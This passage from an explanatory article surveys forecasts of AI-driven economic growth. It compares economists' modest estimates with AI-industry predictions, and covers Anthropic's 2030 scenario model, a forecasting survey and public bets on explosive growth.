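Trammell compares waiting for national totals to change with forecasting the weather by looking out of the window. He suggests following particular goods instead. Economists can trace how much of the spending on a good goes to owners of capital and how much to workers, all the way down the supply chain. In his invented example, $1 of the price of a $5 coffee goes to the café's staff, $1 to its owners and $3 to suppliers. If half of the suppliers' $3 eventually goes to owners of capital, capital's share of the price is 50 percent.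 A share of 100 percent would mean the whole chain could run without human labour. The calculation uses the same kind of input-output tables as Binder's growth estimates.

For semiconductors, Trammell found that the share has always been about 50 percent, although detailed figures appear only every five years. He also recommends watching countries such as Japan, where some industries are more automated, because a method that works there could spread quickly.

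Another sign would be new equipment that produces more for each dollar it costs. *Equations of Motion for an Economy* (2026) finds no sustained improvement in 75 years of US data, which cover the spread of computers and the internet. It calculates that an improvement of 1 percent a year would nearly double the growth rate within about 13 years, the average life of capital in its model. For output to double in weeks, the improvement would have to be many times larger. Such an improvement might first appear in a few automated factories that are too small to affect the average for a whole industry.

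## What growth do forecasters expect, and why do they disagree?

Most published estimates by economists are that AI will add less than three percentage points a year to growth over the next decade. Many people who build AI systems expect growth of 10 percent a year or much more. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham 2025) lists 14 estimates, 12 of them below three points. The lowest comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu. The two highest come from models in which machines eventually do every job. The economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh built one, and researchers at Epoch AI built the other, a simulation of AI investment called GATE.

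Moll and Imas quote higher figures from the AI industry: Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic; Sholto Douglas, a researcher there; and Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, who wrote the essay *Situational Awareness*. The best evidence on what economists expect is a survey by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*.

| Who | Date | Growth a year | Period | Kind of statement |
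|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 2024 | 0.07 points added to productivity growth | Next 10 years | Upper estimate |
| Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues | 2025–26 | 2.5 percent | 2025–29 and 2045–49 | Median forecast |
| Moll and Imas | September 2026 | 4 to 5 percent | Next 10 to 15 years | Baseline, which they say is not a forecast |
| Amodei | February 2026 | 10 to 15 percent | None quoted | What AI could bring about |
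| Korinek and Suh | 2024 | 18 percent | With full automation within 20 years | Model scenario |
| GATE | 2025 | 30 percent | By 2035 | Model result |
| Aschenbrenner | 2024 | 30 percent and beyond | The decade ahead | What could happen |
| Douglas | August 2026 | "Economic doublings" | The 2030s | Advice on what to expect |
| Hanson | 2000 and 2008 | Doubling within weeks | No firm date | Extrapolation from history |

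Some of these figures are less comparable than they look. Cunningham lists the 18 and 30 percent figures as growth on top of the normal rate, but both are total growth rates. Moll and Imas read Douglas's remark as 100 percent annual growth, but two doublings during the 2030s would require only 15 percent a year, and three would require 23 percent.

The people who build a model do not always believe its results. Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, does not personally expect US growth to average 30 percent over the next ten years. GATE calculates what an ideal planner would do, which for 2025 was to invest about $25 trillion in AI, roughly sixty times what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together invested that year. Still, Potlogea and Ho, who helped build GATE, tried a version with uncertain investors and workers who are slow to change jobs. Afterward, they thought explosive growth could happen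 in a wider range of scenarios than they had expected.

### What economists and AI experts predict

Karger and colleagues ran their survey for the Forecasting Research Institute between October 2025 and February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organisations, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. Respondents spent an average of about eight hours on the survey.

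The forecasters predicted US growth first based on everything they believed about the future, and then under each of three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, working as cheaply and reliably as a person could, and robots can help in any home or factory. Economists gave this scenario a 14 percent chance on average, compared with 47 percent for a moderate scenario and 39 percent for a slow one.

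| Median forecast of annual US growth | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, rapid AI | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 percent | 3.3 percent | 2.5 percent | 3.5 percent |
| AI experts | 2.5 percent | 3.7 percent | 3.0 percent | 5.3 percent |
| Superforecasters | 2.5 percent | 3.7 percent | 2.5 percent | 4.0 percent |
| Public | 2.4 percent | 3.5 percent | 2.8 percent | 4.5 percent |

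The forecasts for 2025–29 are weak evidence about the effects of very capable AI, because most of those years come before AI reaches the level described. The forecasts for 2045–49 are more surprising, because machines would by then have outperformed people at most tasks for at least 15 years. Yet the median economist expects growth of 3.5 percent, with a one in ten chance of 7 percent or more. In Jones and Tonetti's faster simulation, which allows for weak links, growth reaches 9.6 percent by 2040.

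Economists most often explained their modest forecasts by slow adoption, noting that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Their other answers also describe an ordinary economy gradually adopting a very good tool, far from one in which robots build power stations and more robots. Even with rapid AI progress, they expect AI to assist with 62 percent of working hours in 2050 and to use 15 percent of US electricity.

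Only about 3 percent of the experts invited to take the survey completed it, and the economists who did were younger, more often European and less published than those invited. Reweighting the answers to correct for some of this changed the results little. The survey page also displayed past growth prominently, which Karger and colleagues think may have pulled forecasts towards it. Separately, the institute found that roughly four in five respondents in every group expected little visible change in the world between 2026 and the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026).

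### How Anthropic's economists get to 15 percent

In September 2026 Korinek, Jones and colleagues, writing for the Anthropic Institute, published a model that calculates US growth up to 2030 from assumptions about AI. They stress that their three scenarios "are not predictions" and give them no probabilities.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect by 2030, as a share of all work | 20 percent | 30 percent | 50 percent |
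| How much of that work firms actually use AI for | 20 percent | 40 percent | 60 percent |
| Resulting share of all tasks | 4 percent | 12 percent | 30 percent |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35 percent | 57 percent | 123 percent |
| Share of AI's work done without a person | 50 percent | 75 percent | 90 percent |
| GDP in 2030, compared with no AI | 1.6 percent higher | 8.3 percent higher | 32 percent higher |
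| Growth in the year to 2030 | 2.4 percent | 5.4 percent | 15.4 percent |
| Unemployment | 3.9 percent | 4.6 percent | 11.9 percent |

The growth rates are continuous, so 15.4 percent compounds to nearly 17 percent over a full year.

Like Jones and Tonetti's, the model gives each task to people or capital, whichever is cheaper. It sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at one half. It assumes that AI creates no new tasks for people and affects only office, professional, managerial and sales jobs, which employ 62 percent of workers. All three scenarios start from the same estimates for mid-2026, when AI could affect 14 percent of work and firms used it for a tenth of that, or 1.4 percent of all tasks. In the extreme scenario, the share of tasks for which firms use AI grows to 30 percent in three and a half years, doubling about every nine or ten months.

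The extreme scenario would require investing an extra half or so of GDP every year. In that scenario, the capital stock in 2030 is 56 percent larger than it would be without AI, and by a rough calculation this contributes more to the extra output than higher productivity does. Capital in the model is normally worth 3.5 years of output, so the extra capital is worth almost two years of GDP, and the economy would have to build it in three and a half years. By comparison, the four big technology companies plan to spend roughly 2 percent of US GDP in 2026.

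Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a more generous supply of capital than past saving would allow. They argue that computing equipment can attract investors worldwide and takes only a year or two to build. If capital responded to higher returns a third as strongly as they assume, GDP in 2030 would be 21 percent higher than without AI, instead of 32 percent.

However, the model leaves out advances in robotics and important feedback between research and automation, both of which could make growth faster. The lack of robotics is the main reason it stops at 2030. AI-assisted research raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6 percent in the extreme scenario, so the 15 percent comes from the rapid spread of AI through office work and the investment that goes with it. Such a surge would fade as AI ran out of office work to take over, rather than start the hyperbolic growth that Jones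 has modelled elsewhere.

Amodei's range of 10 to 15 percent is thus close to what economists at his own company call extreme. EconoTimes reports that Jack Clark, another Anthropic leader, has argued that US GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030 under conditions like a singularity, a prospect he called outlandish. US GDP was about $29 trillion in 2024, so Clark's figure is almost exactly the level at which the extreme scenario ends.

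### A bet on 15 percent

In August 2026 five people bet on whether US real GDP per person will rise by at least 15 percent within a year at any time up to the end of 2033 (*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, 2026).

| Expects such a year | Stake | Expects none | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| William MacAskill | $10,000 | Ben Moll | $40,000 |
| Samuel Albanie | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |
| Tom Cohen | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |

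The test compares each quarter with the highest level reached up to a year earlier, so a rebound from a recession does not count. Only humans count as people, even if official statistics later include AI systems in the population. The stakes rise with consumer prices, and the bet ends as soon as official figures show a qualifying quarter. The fast-growth side would win if growth matched the final year of Anthropic's extreme scenario.

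At odds of four to one, the two sides break even if the chance of such a year is 20 percent, though that figure is not anyone's forecast. Moll and Ho presumably think the chance is lower, while MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen presumably think it is higher, perhaps much higher, since money would matter less to them in a much richer world. *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, calls this a genuine disagreement and sides with Moll.

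EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026), which draws on a post by Arnold Kling, reports that others had taken sides by November. It puts the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on the fast-growth side and Robin Hanson on the other, though neither appears in the August terms. Hanson's position is consistent with his own forecast, since he can expect the economy to double within weeks after the next transition and still doubt that the transition will come by 2033.

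### What they disagree about

Forecasters disagree about when AI will be able to do most work. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Erdil contrasts two ways of extrapolating. The first, which he says Hanson likes to use, projects forward the share of the economy that AI has automated. That share is still tiny, so this method puts full automation centuries away. Erdil and Besiroglu instead count the major abilities that AI has gained as computing power has grown, and ask how many are still missing. Their method gives a much earlier date, but it depends on knowing what the missing abilities are.

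Much of the gap between published estimates comes from such assumptions. Acemoglu used existing estimates that AI could affect 20 percent of tasks and that automating 23 percent of those would be profitable within ten years, which gives 4.6 percent of all tasks. Using the same equations, Korinek and colleagues get a result close to Acemoglu's in their modest scenario and growth of 15 percent in their extreme one. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) similarly concludes that estimates differ largely because AI researchers expect machines with general human abilities and most economists do not.

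Karger and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion from their survey. For 2025–29, economists' disagreement about growth within each AI scenario was about fifty times as large as their disagreement about which scenario will happen. AI experts gave moderate or rapid AI progress almost the same probability as economists did, 62 percent against 61, but expected more growth from it.

The factor of fifty arises partly because these economists expect so little growth from AI. If rapid progress adds only one percentage point to growth, its probability hardly affects the forecast. For someone who thinks it would bring 30 percent growth, raising its probability from 7 to 20 percent, the range covered by the middle half of the economists' estimates, adds more than three points to expected growth. Respondents may also have pictured different things from the same scenario. The survey is good evidence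 that economists disagree with one another about the effects of capable AI, but weaker evidence about why they differ from people like Aschenbrenner, whose views the sample may not have captured.

How fast AI spreads matters as much as what it can do. In Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026), Korinek points out that even amazing AI will have no economic impact if nobody uses it. In the extreme scenario, firms use AI for 60 percent of the work it can affect by 2030. In the other survey, economists expected AI to assist with 24 percent of working hours by then, even if it progressed rapidly. The measures differ, but the economists clearly expect slower adoption. Slow adoption would matter less if a new automated sector could outgrow the existing economy, as in Binder's model.

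That possibility depends on robots. Office and professional work earns about 37 percent of income in Anthropic's model. If AI supplied unlimited amounts of that work and nothing else changed, output would rise by only 60 percent under the weak-link formula, equal to about three years of growth at the extreme scenario's pace. New capital and displaced workers could extend the growth, but Binder's estimate of roughly yearly doubling requires machines that can also do physical work. Survey respondents who departed from the scenario descriptions usually assumed that robots would lag behind.

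Forecasters also start from different assumptions. Some economists doubted that a rich country could sustain double-digit growth because none has, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its survey. Respondents with the highest growth forecasts tended to start from the scientific breakthroughs they expected AI to make.

Moll and Imas suspect that AI insiders generalise from their own surroundings. They suggest asking how much richer people will be in 15 years before working out the growth rate. Becoming twice as rich in that time requires growth of 4.7 percent a year, and becoming ten times as rich requires 16.6 percent. This is a useful check on careless forecasts. But people's sense of what is plausible is also shaped by a century and a half of 2 percent growth, so the exercise cannot show whether that history is still a good guide.

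Asking people about AI first can produce a higher growth figure. When Korinek and colleagues asked nearly 11,000 American adults what AI would be able to do, how widely people would use it and how much time it would save, the typical answers implied growth of 5.3 percent in the year to 2030. When Karger and colleagues asked members of the public directly about growth, the median answer was 2.4 percent for 2025–29. The surveys covered different periods and samples, but the gap may also arise because many people haven't worked out what their expectations of AI imply for the economy.

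### Few odds on explosive growth, and none on weeks

Only a few forecasts give a probability for growth of 15 percent or more, and none of them covers doubling in months or weeks. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that superforecasters in an earlier tournament gave a 3.8 percent chance that world growth would exceed 15 percent in at least one year by 2070. *Explosive Growth Bet*, by the economist Bryan Caplan on Bet On It, describes a wager between Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders on growth of 30 percent. They staked shares in a stock index fund, which would probably gain value in a boom.

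| Event | By | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| US output per person rises 15 percent in a year | End of 2033 | 20 percent (break-even odds of the Moll bet) |
| World output rises 15 percent in a year | 2070 | 3.8 percent (superforecasters) |
| World output or energy use rises 30 percent in a year | Start of 2043 | 20 percent (break-even odds of the Barnett bet) |
| Explosive growth, if AI can broadly replace human labour | 2100 | About 50 percent (Erdil and Besiroglu) |
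| World output doubles in months or weeks | Any date | None given |

Karger and colleagues could not have measured the probability of the economy doubling within weeks, because they capped their combined forecasts at 10 percent growth a year, although some experts had predicted much more. Hanson gave a doubling time but no probability. An economy that doubles within weeks has also grown by more than 30 percent in a year, so the doubling cannot be more likely than growth above 30 percent. How much less likely it is depends mainly on whether someone can design machinery that copies itself in weeks, and none of these forecasters was asked about that.
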